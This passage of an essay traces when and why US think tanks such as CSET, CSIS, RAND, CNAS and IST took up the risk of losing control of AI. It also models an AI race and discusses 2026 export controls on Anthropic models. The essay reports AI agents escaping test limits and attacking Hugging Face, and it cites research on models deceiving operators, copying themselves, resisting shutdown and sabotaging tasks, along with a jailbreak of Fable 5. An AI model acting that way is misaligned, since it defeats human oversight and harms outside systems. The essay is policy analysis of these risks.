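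The group didn't settle on strong recommendations. Toner and colleagues set out options, mostly for getting information out of the companies, such as voluntary or mandatory disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. They noted that new laws in California and the European Union did little to reveal how automated AI research was. Some participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warned that strict legal duties could lead companies to share less by giving their lawyers more control over what they disclosed.

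Toner and colleagues also discussed international competition, a familiar subject from CSET's work on China. If AI does the research, whoever has the most chips can run the most automated researchers, so controls on computing power could let the United States and its allies slow down competitors. They added that allied governments might consider using their intelligence services to find out how far foreign companies had gotten.

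### CSIS from 2023 to early 2026

CSIS approached AI safety through the government institutions set up to work on it. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and develop better ways to test them. Other countries followed, and in October 2024 CSIS published recommendations by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson on what the new international network of these institutes should aim for and how its members should work together. The recommendations dealt more with institutions than with the behavior of AI systems, but they were closer to loss of control than anything Allen's program was known for in 2022.

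The program's podcast followed the news in the same way. In October 2025, after California passed its law on frontier AI, Allen and Sadie McCullough recorded an episode on what it meant for AI safety. In February 2026 the podcast interviewed Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, the review that Bengio led. Covering a difficult subject through an interview takes little work, because the guests have already done the research.

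CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which covers all of its programs, lists 14 publications dated from late September 2025 to mid-February 2026. Going by the titles, one is about AI safety, one is about Chinese access to chips, and one is about confusion over what "agentic AI" means. The rest cover subjects like warfare, electricity and AI policy in other countries. This is a small selection, and titles don't show everything a publication covers, but CSIS as a whole was clearly writing about more than China by then. CSIS still introduces the page by saying that "the race for AI dominance" will decide who shapes the global order.

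When CSIS appointed Aalok Mehta in November 2025, it included frontier models in his agenda as part of the "full AI stack" in which the United States should innovate and compete, along with data centers and applications. Mehta spoke of giving policymakers "concrete tools" for responsible development and broad adoption. Neither CSIS nor Mehta mentioned systems escaping control, the subject he would spend August 2026 on.

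### After the agents broke out

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their limits during testing and acted against real outside systems.

OpenAI made the best-known disclosure on July 21. One week later, Toner published an op-ed in *Fortune* titled *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Hugging Face is the company whose systems the agents had attacked. According to CSET, she argued that oversight has to go beyond pre-release testing and cover the advanced systems companies use internally.

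In January, Toner and colleagues had already written that lawmakers should consider whether their rules cover AI that companies use only in-house, and that the EU's AI Act might not reach such systems if they run outside Europe. CSET had similarly written a plan for controls on chipmaking equipment before officials wrote theirs.

Reporters then began calling Toner for comment. CSET's notice *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports her comments in the *Washington Post* on August 10 about whether companies can control increasingly capable models. On August 18 the *New York Times* published an interview with her that, according to CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026), covered AI systems that hack, deceive people and coordinate with each other. *TIME* quoted her on the race to automate AI research. The newspapers wrote the alarming headlines, and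 press interviews don't amount to a research program. But CSET was promoting its director's views on loss of control to a national audience, which it had no occasion to do in 2021.

CSIS published a commentary by its AI director and held a public event on August 24, almost five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Other think tanks had responded sooner, CNAS (2026) on July 27 and IST on August 6. The CSIS commentary, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), said that the episode exposed deep flaws in the cybersecurity of the frontier laboratories and in the regulatory structures that oversee AI. Cybersecurity was a natural way for CSIS to approach the subject, because Washington has agencies and committees for it, and officials who would dismiss a paper on misaligned AI know how to respond to a security breach.

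CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) lists the speakers at an event CSIS held with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a nonprofit. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who sits on the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, gave the keynote. Toner was on the panel and Mehta moderated, so the directors of the two AI programs were now publicly discussing what to do when AI agents escape containment.

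According to the timestamps for the podcast version of CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the panelists spent about twelve minutes, over three segments, on incident reporting and less than four on competition between the United States and China. They also discussed who is liable when an AI agent commits a crime and how to get more technical talent into government.

LawAI called afterward for mandatory reporting of incidents and the power to investigate serious ones, but the other participants didn't necessarily share that position. LawAI's managing director for US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks".

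According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents" on October 16. The agencies used the term for significant actions that highly capable agents take without direction from an operator or attacker, and that exceed the limits of their task or of human oversight. The term is broader than loss of control because it includes incidents that operators can still contain. The guidance gave think tanks a government document on the subject that they could criticize and help revise, which they had lacked in 2020.

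CSET kept writing about competition. Andrew Lohn's report on it came out in September 2026, while the incidents were still in the news.

### What the timing supports

CSET held its workshop with Google DeepMind in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release and a month after Senator Schumer launched his AI framework. Either new evidence from ChatGPT or new demand from policymakers could have prompted the workshop, and it is hard to tell which from the dates because both arrived at about the same time.

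July 2025 is much more useful for separating the causes, because only some of them then favored writing about loss of control. The White House had turned away from AI safety in January. Toner and colleagues wrote that outside the frontier companies, the idea that automated AI research could matter hugely was in many circles "almost unheard of", and that they wanted more people to hear about it. With so little outside interest, CSET can't have been responding to demand. It wasn't following a new director either. But the technology had changed a great deal. Companies were using AI to build AI, and researchers had published experiments on models that sabotage their tasks or pick up bad behavior in training, several of which Toner and colleagues cite.

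For CSET, the timing supports both the explanation that it was waiting for evidence and the explanation that its leaders had thought the risk too remote. These are hard to separate, because someone who thought a risk remote and changed her mind when AI systems improved would act much like someone who had been waiting for evidence. But the strict version of the evidence explanation, that CSET would not publish without data, looks wrong. CSET published without a dataset and advised governments to prepare, while admitting that data might never settle the question in time. Either it had relaxed its standards or it had never applied them as strictly as its talk of being data-driven suggested.

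CSIS fits the explanation based on demand better, because it tended to write about things that governments were already doing. It wrote about safety institutes once governments had founded them and about California's law once the state had passed it. Senators' questions in 2023 hadn't been enough to redirect it, but it gave loss of control its full attention once there was an actual break-in for Congress to ask about.

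But that break-in was also the best evidence yet, and Mehta, who had worked at OpenAI, had been in charge for nine months. In August 2026, evidence, demand and staff all favored attention to loss of control. Public mood was also changing for other reasons. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that anger about data centers had merged with fear of misaligned AI since about early August. It would be easier to judge how much the new director mattered if CSIS had held its event under Allen, or if the incident had happened before Mehta arrived.

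Explanations that center on Open Philanthropy fit the timing least well. Open Philanthropy may have helped CSET start on loss of control earlier, since it paid for most of the center and for the program that sent Beers there. But CSIS took up the subject without Open Philanthropy's help, and paid for its August event with general funding. The scrutiny that followed Politico's 2023 investigation doesn't seem to have kept CSET away from the subject either, since CSET took it up about a year before CSIS.

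## How similar institutes behaved

Other institutes that advise the same officials as CSET and CSIS did not all take up loss of control at about the same time, which suggests that government demand alone didn't decide what think tanks wrote. The differences between institutes help show which of the other explanations matter.

### RAND under Matheny

RAND does much of its research for government agencies, so the studies they commission are good evidence of what officials wanted studied. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is RAND's most vivid work on loss of control, and nobody in government commissioned it. The paper says it was "independently initiated". RAND paid for it from its own income and from gifts by donors including Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge.

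RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times with different players, who took the roles of the president's most senior national security advisers. They first had to respond to a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. In the second stage, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks for no known reason. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second stage.

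The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND's staff wrote it into the scenario. It did produce a list of things the government would need but lacked, such as a response plan and a quick way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model. RAND researchers had described this format, the "Day After" exercise, in a book by 2003. Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems that nobody understands well yet, so CSET could have run one in 2019 without any data.

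Other work at RAND better fits the explanation based on standards of evidence. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues cited signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying that researchers had found in advanced models. In 2019 they would have had almost no such findings to cite. They also noted that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting.

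RAND also took the subject to Congress. On March 25, 2025, two months after the White House turned away from AI safety, RAND vice president Jim Mitre testified before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), listed as one problem an AI that could "break out of the box" and act as an independent power. The others concerned weapons, the balance of power and races between countries. Mitre asked officials to plan both for a loss of control and for China getting ahead. RAND's interest came before the hearing, since Mitre drew the testimony from a paper he had co-written that February.

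Officials disagreed about whether they wanted this kind of help. Matheny said RAND had helped the Biden White House draft its executive order on AI in 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to him complaining that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the order. RAND's spokesperson had said its staff only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

Matheny had run RAND since leaving the White House in 2022. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, citing his past work, including at CSET. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million, which Matheny put into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, bringing the total for the three gifts to $22 million.

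Matheny spent part of the October gift on a new center for China studies, according to *RAND Corporation* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He used Open Philanthropy's money for research on China at both RAND and CSET. The funder trusted him to choose how to spend it, so nobody can say how much the funding, rather than his own priorities, shaped RAND's agenda.

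### CNAS and a grant of $156,770

CNAS resembles CSET more than the other institutes do. It has worked on chips, China and military AI for years, and Open Philanthropy has been a major donor. In 2018 it published Danzig's warning about losing control of technology. That same year the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, paid for a two-year project on AI and international security.

Open Philanthropy then quickly increased its support. In October 2020, it gave $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Good Ventures lists about $5.1 million to CNAS for AI governance from July 2022, and another $8.3 million in June 2025 for its AI Security and Stability program.

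CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* lists "misalignment or loss of control" among the risks the program's staff study. But it is one item in the first of five areas of work, and the other four are about computing power, military AI, Chinese decision-making and economic policy. None of the 24 publications and other works the page recommends has misalignment or loss of control in its title, and most are about military AI or China. By this rough measure, CNAS had much the same imbalance as CSET.

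A different donor paid CNAS to study the risk directly. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to start a project on how the US government would detect and respond to misaligned AI. The donor suggested studying whistleblower protection, a safety review board, and ways to adapt existing crisis plans to AI.

The result was very probably *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report in which Egan, Michaels and Withers thank Founders Pledge for its support. They recommend protecting AI whistleblowers, creating a way to review incidents, and updating the federal playbooks for responding to them. All three recommendations closely follow the donor's suggestions.

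Founders Pledge wrote about existential threats from misaligned AI, but Egan and colleagues took a quite different tone. They began with the Trump administration's "pro-innovation approach" and argued that managing risks would protect American leadership, because a disaster could turn the public against AI as nuclear accidents had turned people against nuclear power. They mentioned loss of control in a list that also included cyberattacks and biological weapons. A donor had funded work on the subject, but the researchers presented it in terms that officials in 2025 would accept.

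None of the three had an obvious background in AI safety. Janet Egan had worked for the Australian government and Caleb Withers for New Zealand's, while Spencer Michaels had studied Russian and law. CSET therefore didn't need to hire specialists before it could publish something similar. Egan and colleagues also addressed the lack of evidence, writing that most early proposals for regulation would have to rely on projections, but that waiting for threats to appear could leave too little time to develop safeguards.

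The grant to CNAS equals about 0.15 percent of the $105 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET. CNAS also used staff and contacts that other donors had paid for, so the full cost was higher. Even so, Open Philanthropy could have paid for a CSET report on loss of control with a tiny part of its support.

The project may also have helped CNAS react faster in July 2026. Six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Egan and Ruby Scanlon published CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). They called the attack a clear example of misalignment and proposed extending federal oversight to models that companies use only internally. They also wanted more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced AI. The center had about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart had about $88 million.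 The November report already had an appendix on the center's budget. CSIS, which had no such project, responded later.

### Later arrivals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) took up loss of control because officials knew so little about it. In April 2025, technical and policy experts in an IST working group said that AI companies and researchers were studying loss of control in detail, while policymakers barely knew what it meant. IST's staff ran two crisis exercises to check this and concluded that the gap existed. Under the explanation based on government demand, officials' lack of interest would instead have been a reason to write about something else.

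The main result was the report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026). The report borrows a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts list the signs that would come before a serious threat and then watch for them. It lists seven signs, including systems deceiving their operators or getting resources they aren't allowed to have. Its warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when controls have failed and people can do little to contain the damage.

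Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was no hard evidence of loss of control yet, although all seven signs of it had already appeared in research or real use. So they published a way to watch for loss of control before it happened. They had national security experience too, since Steven Kelly had worked for the FBI and the National Security Council.

In September 2025, five months after the working group raised the subject, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that covered loss-of-control scenarios. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded IST's report, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thanked it for allowing them to "continue this project", which suggests that the idea came before this funding.

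At the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization and think tank, the writing on loss of control came from one adjunct fellow, Gordon Goldstein. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay from around spring 2026, he warned about people who might misuse AI to make weapons and about AI models that deceive people and try to escape control. For the second warning, he relied heavily on tests published by AI companies and outside labs.

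Goldstein expected Washington to stay deadlocked for years, so he asked AI companies to agree on common standards and pay for a joint research effort. His appeal to companies suggests he wasn't writing only what officials asked for. The essay names no funder and gives only Goldstein's own views, so it is weak evidence of what CFR's leaders wanted. But it shows that an institute needs little in order to publish on the subject. CSIS also lets its authors give their own views, so it could have run a similar essay.

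The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which works on threats to the United States and its allies, is a possible fifth case. Its AI fellow, Leah Siskind, studies how hostile states and groups use AI. On August 7, 2026, she wrote about the Hugging Face attack in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?*, published in The National Interest. She objected to describing the agents' escape as something that had happened to OpenAI, because people there had loosened the models' safety limits for the test and given them a tool that could reach the internet. Like CSIS, she took up loss of control in response to a security failure.

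### Money, leaders and timing

The table lists the four main cases. RAND and CFR are large, so their staff may have written about the subject before the dates shown.

| Institute | Representative work | Funder | Leader or main author | Early treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Smith and colleagues, 2025 | RAND's own income and several donors | Jason Matheny, president | Senate testimony, September 2023 |
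| CNAS | Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Founders Pledge | Janet Egan | Danzig's report, 2018 |
| IST | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, February 2026 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Mariami Tkeshelashvili | Working group, April 2025 |
| CFR | Goldstein, about spring 2026 | None named | Gordon Goldstein | The same essay |

Government demand alone can't explain why these dates are so far apart. The institutes' audiences differ somewhat, since RAND works directly for agencies and IST brings in people from AI companies, but all four want to influence the same national policies.

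Apart from Danzig's report, the work that dealt directly with loss of control came out in 2025 and 2026, when CSET and then CSIS were also taking up the subject. The institutes probably had a shared reason for acting at that time. Better evidence is the most likely one, because the White House had just lost interest and the reports from RAND and IST both relied on new findings about how models behave. Growing interest in Congress may have helped too.

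This comparison includes only institutes that wrote about loss of control, so it may make the subject look easier to take up than it was. Other think tanks with the same donors and the same kind of leader may never have written about it.

Four or five cases also can't show whether money or leadership mattered more. CNAS had a grant to study loss of control, but Egan and her colleagues may have wanted to study it anyway. RAND had both a leader who knew the arguments and a donor who trusted him. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare an institute whose leader was worried about loss of control but had no money to study it with one that had the money but whose leader didn't care.

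Matheny ran CSET with Open Philanthropy's money from 2019 to early 2021, and the center published almost nothing on loss of control. He then ran RAND with money from the same donor, and its researchers soon held exercises about rogue AI agents. Neither his views nor the donor's support alone can explain the difference. RAND is much larger than CSET and can cover more subjects, but the biggest change between the two periods was in what AI systems could do.

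CSET held its workshop on automated AI R&D in July 2025, after he left, and RAND published its report on emergency plans for loss of control at the end of that month. This timing suggests the same conclusion.

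## Whether the China research helped or hurt AI safety

CSET's ideas about chips had reached the White House by the time RAND, CNAS and IST were writing about loss of control. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether that made a catastrophe less likely.

Supporters of the research argue that a country with a comfortable lead in AI can slow down and make its systems safe without falling behind. The biggest AI models also need large numbers of scarce chips, so a government that controls the chips has some power over who trains those models. A few developers can reach an agreement more easily than many. Officials who trust an institute's work on China may also listen when it warns them about safety.

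Critics think the research made an AI race with China look respectable in Washington, reduced the chances of an agreement with Beijing, and gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. They also object that a funder worried about catastrophe spent more than $100 million on a center that mostly studied other subjects.

CSET doesn't fit clearly on either side of this dispute. Some effective altruists remember it as a calming influence because, under Matheny, it showed that China's AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. In their view, its staff did this partly because they feared that exaggerated claims would contribute to an arms race. Others see the export controls as simply an attempt to beat China. One reply is that the controls mostly set China back without speeding up American AI.

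CSET corrected an inflated estimate of China's AI spending, and it also drew up a plan to keep China from making advanced chips. These two pieces of work could easily have had opposite effects on how carefully people build AI.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked when a team racing to build the first very powerful AI would skimp on safety to win.

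Each team has a capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

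Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by making its safety more than *Δ* lower than the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

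The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place. It therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead grows by half | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 25% |
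| Lead and enmity both grow by half | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity by two-thirds | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Enmity falls by a third | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 25% |

Supporters of the chip controls have the second row in mind, and critics have the fourth. A policy that widens the lead makes the leader more careful only if it raises enmity by a smaller proportion than it widens the lead. Nobody can measure the lead or the enmity well enough to say which row describes the United States and China.

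The number of teams matters too, because when there are more teams, one is usually close behind the leader. If *μ* is 0.9 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent with two teams and 85 percent with five. Controls that removed two of the five teams would lower it to about 78 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a team that takes risks to make up for low capability is then less likely to win.

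"Racing to the Precipice" also reports a surprising result, that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the chance of disaster in the model is 55 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 70 percent if everyone knows every team's capability. That looks bad for CSET, which became known for reporting how far along China was.

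However, Armstrong and colleagues compared accurate knowledge with ignorance, whereas Washington in 2019 had mistaken beliefs. Suppose the leader in the first row of the table thinks its lead is 0.10 when it is really 0.30. By the same formula, it would cut its safety from 0.50 to about 0.17. Correcting an exaggerated fear of China would then make the race safer, which is what CSET's defenders say its research did.

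### A lead of nine months

Armstrong and colleagues measured the lead in capability, but the argument is easier to follow in months. Suppose an American developer could finish a dangerously capable system on January 1 and its closest Chinese competitor could finish one on October 1. This nine-month lead is the middle of the range Toner gave in September 2025. If making the system safe takes six months, the American developer can finish that work on July 1 and still be three months ahead.

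Now suppose the lead is only three months, so the Chinese competitor finishes on April 1. If the American developer does all the safety work, it finishes three months later. If it does half, the two finish together. If the Chinese competitor has skipped safety work altogether, the world gets an unsafe system on April 1 however careful the American developer is.

A nine-month lead also does no good if the leader doesn't spend it on safety. If the American developer skips the safety work and finishes on January 1, the system arrives as early as it would have in a tied race and is just as dangerous. This can't happen in the model, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the leader wants to avoid a disaster and spends as much of its lead on safety as it can. But a company that doubts there will be a disaster has no reason to use its lead that way.

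The leading company's closest competitor may be another American company, which export controls don't slow down. If that competitor is two months behind, the leader can spend only two months on safety without losing first place, however large its lead over China.

Supporters of an American lead can reply that Washington has power over American companies but not Chinese ones. If the United States were nine months ahead, Congress could require every American developer to do six months of safety work without any of them falling behind China. This is probably the best version of the argument for a lead, but it works only if the government wants to use the lead this way. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy suggests otherwise, because it treated moving too slowly as the greater risk.

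Developers sometimes hold back on their own. Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview of its Mythos model about two months before it released related models in June 2026, as Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The company was worried about what hackers could do with it. But Anthropic delayed only the model's wide release and could keep developing its successors in the meantime. It is unclear whether it would have waited if a Chinese company had been three months behind.

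It is just as hard to say how many months of the American lead came from the chip controls. That would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if Nvidia had kept selling its best chips to China, and how much of the policy would have existed without CSET. The second question is probably impossible to answer, because several people from CSET were in the White House when officials wrote the rules.

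### What people expected in 2022

Forecasts from the time are easier to examine. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, posted a week after the Biden administration announced the rules, poppinfresh (2022) asked readers of an effective altruism forum how the rules would affect the risk of catastrophe. The post relied heavily on Gregory Allen's explanation of the rules for CSIS.

poppinfresh didn't know whether the rules would hold China back for years or for decades, and thought they might eventually produce a strong Chinese AI industry with no ties to the American one. The effect on war was also unclear. Countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting, though the evidence that trade keeps the peace is mixed. On the other hand, if the most dangerous time is when one power overtakes another, delaying that time could prevent a war.

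A commenter called aogara expected the export controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years and thought this was good, because in aogara's view China cared little about catastrophic AI risk. But aogara also saw a drawback that supporters of the controls often leave out. A government that allows chip sales to China can threaten to end them unless Chinese developers follow safety standards, but it can't make that threat once it has already ended the sales.

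CSET originally proposed withholding chipmaking machines from China but still selling chips to civilian buyers there. That plan would have kept more of the allies' leverage, because they could have attached safety conditions to the chip sales. The Biden administration banned sales of the best chips to every Chinese buyer, which gave up much of this leverage for a more immediate effect.

aogara noted that the choice depends on how soon very advanced AI will arrive. If it is five years away, slowing China by three years matters a great deal. If it is 30 years away, China has plenty of time to build its own chip industry, and a country that can still influence Chinese developers at that point is better off than one that slowed them down decades earlier.

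Commenters also discussed the danger of Chinese self-sufficiency. aogara gave the example of CodeGeeX, a language model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Wei Dai pointed out that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made those chips for Huawei and could no longer do so under the new rules. The example therefore showed how much China still relied on foreign factories.

Huawei's 2023 phone, which had an advanced Chinese-made chip, supports the critics only up to a point, because China had decided to build its own chip industry before CSET existed. No one can observe how much of China's progress would have happened anyway.

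Thomas Kwa, another commenter, listed three effects: fewer players, a better chance that an American developer builds advanced AI first, and possibly more conflict. He noted that these push in different directions and didn't claim to know the net effect. That was reasonable in October 2022, and later evidence hasn't settled the question.

### Relations with Beijing

Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, warned in the same discussion that China would take the rules as a sign that it was in an arms race. He thought they could push China to put even more money and talent into AI. He also said he was far from an expert on China.

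By then, though, China had plenty of other reasons to think so, including the American controls on ZTE in 2018. The contest was already under way when CSET joined it. CSET's good data and university affiliation may have made the contest look more respectable, but there is no way to know what would have happened without them.

The charge that this research hurt AI safety fits CSIS better than CSET, because CSIS still presents AI as a race for dominance and, unlike CSET, did little to calm fears of China.

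aogara thought there was little chance of an agreement on AI safety for the chip controls to ruin. A commenter called ofer asked for evidence and quoted principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, had published in 2019. They include cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race" and continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. aogara conceded that the controls' effect on the chance of an agreement was unclear. The principles show that some people in Beijing were thinking about these risks three years before the controls, but not what the Chinese government would have agreed to.

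However, the Chinese military had already refused to discuss AI accidents with Allen in 2021, before the October 2022 rules, so the rules can't have caused that refusal. They may still have made later talks harder.

Toner thinks the controls on chipmaking equipment did little additional harm to relations with China, but that the controls on chips are open to debate. Her claim about equipment is plausible, because China already couldn't get the most advanced machines and relations were already bad. It also reflects well on CSET, whose research was mostly about equipment.

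If she is right, CSET deserves less blame for the damage than its critics think. It still deserves some, because a reader in the White House could take Flynn's warning against controlling chips alone as advice on how to make chip controls work.

### Export controls on two AI models

In June 2026, export controls became a tool for governing AI models directly. This is a useful test of the claim that governments can use such controls to improve safety.

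On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, including some meant to stop hackers from using it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher then found a way around the safeguards, or "jailbreak", and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it.

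At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

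#### The grounds for the order

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies of Lutnick's letter but reported his reasons differently. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times) that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both may be describing the same passage, which Reuters took as a reason and Bloomberg as a legal citation.

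Anthropic believed the jailbreak was the real cause. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official told Fox Business that the government acted because the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough.

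All of these accounts are about misuse or how Anthropic treated the government. None mentions a model acting outside its limits on its own. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says the administration "caught the AI safety bug", which is fair if safety includes keeping hackers from using a model, but it isn't evidence that officials were worried about loss of control.

The form of the order suggests the same thing, because Lutnick restricted access by nationality, and a system that escapes its operators is just as dangerous when they are American. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept both models running for every American customer. The order would also have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from studying the models, including any who worked on making them safe.

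#### What the government got

On June 26, Lutnick let selected companies and organizations use Mythos 5, but not Fable (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models (The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

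The government got the country's most talked-about AI model switched off within hours of sending one letter, and less than three weeks later it had a promise of cooperation on models not yet built. This supports the idea that the government has leverage over AI developers. A future administration that worried about loss of control could ask for tests of that risk in the same way. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

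But export controls may not give the government much power over AI models. They worked partly because Anthropic complied at once, and export control experts told Reuters that the Commerce Department might lack the authority to impose them. Users reach these models over the internet, while the models stay on servers usually located in the United States, so it isn't clear that anyone exports anything. Sherman (2026) argued in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have a much worse record than controls on physical goods.

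The order also restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. Developers need chips to train a model in the first place, so the episode doesn't test whether a government could slow dangerous training by controlling chips. American export controls on chips also don't let the US government slow training at American companies, which develop many of the most capable models.

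CSET deserves little credit or blame for the June order. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that predated the center, and CSET had advised against targeting software. Still, the chip controls had made it normal for the Commerce Department to make decisions about advanced AI. An official who wanted to stop a model in June 2026 could use the department's licensing rules, but had no law written for unsafe AI.

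### Credibility and its price

aogara named CSET and CNAS in October 2022 as the two leading think tanks that explicitly cared about catastrophic AI risk. CSET had published almost nothing on loss of control by then. Its supporters were giving it credit for what it might do once officials trusted it.

Officials came to trust CSET, and Toner later spoke to Congress about frontier AI. But her time on OpenAI's board would have interested Congress and reporters whatever CSET had written about chips. To show that the China research helped AI safety, someone would need to find officials who listened to CSET about safety because they had relied on that research. Such officials may well exist, and interviews could identify them, so this claim is easier to check than most in the dispute.

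The complaint about money holds only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent CSET's grants on safety. Open Philanthropy funded alignment research separately, so the grants didn't come out of a fund for alignment. Without CSET, it might have given the money to alignment researchers or another policy institute, or kept it for later, and even the people who made the decision might not know which.

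The funder also didn't have to choose between work on China and work on loss of control, because a project as small as the one Founders Pledge paid for at CNAS would not have displaced any work on China. The better criticism is that the funder spent a lot on advisers but little on making sure they had something to say about loss of control, the risk it was worried about.

The time of people who understood the risk of losing control of AI was probably harder to replace than the money. If Flynn and Zwetsloot had not been working on chips and talent, in 2020 they might have written the first good policy papers on that risk, though perhaps nobody in government would have read them.
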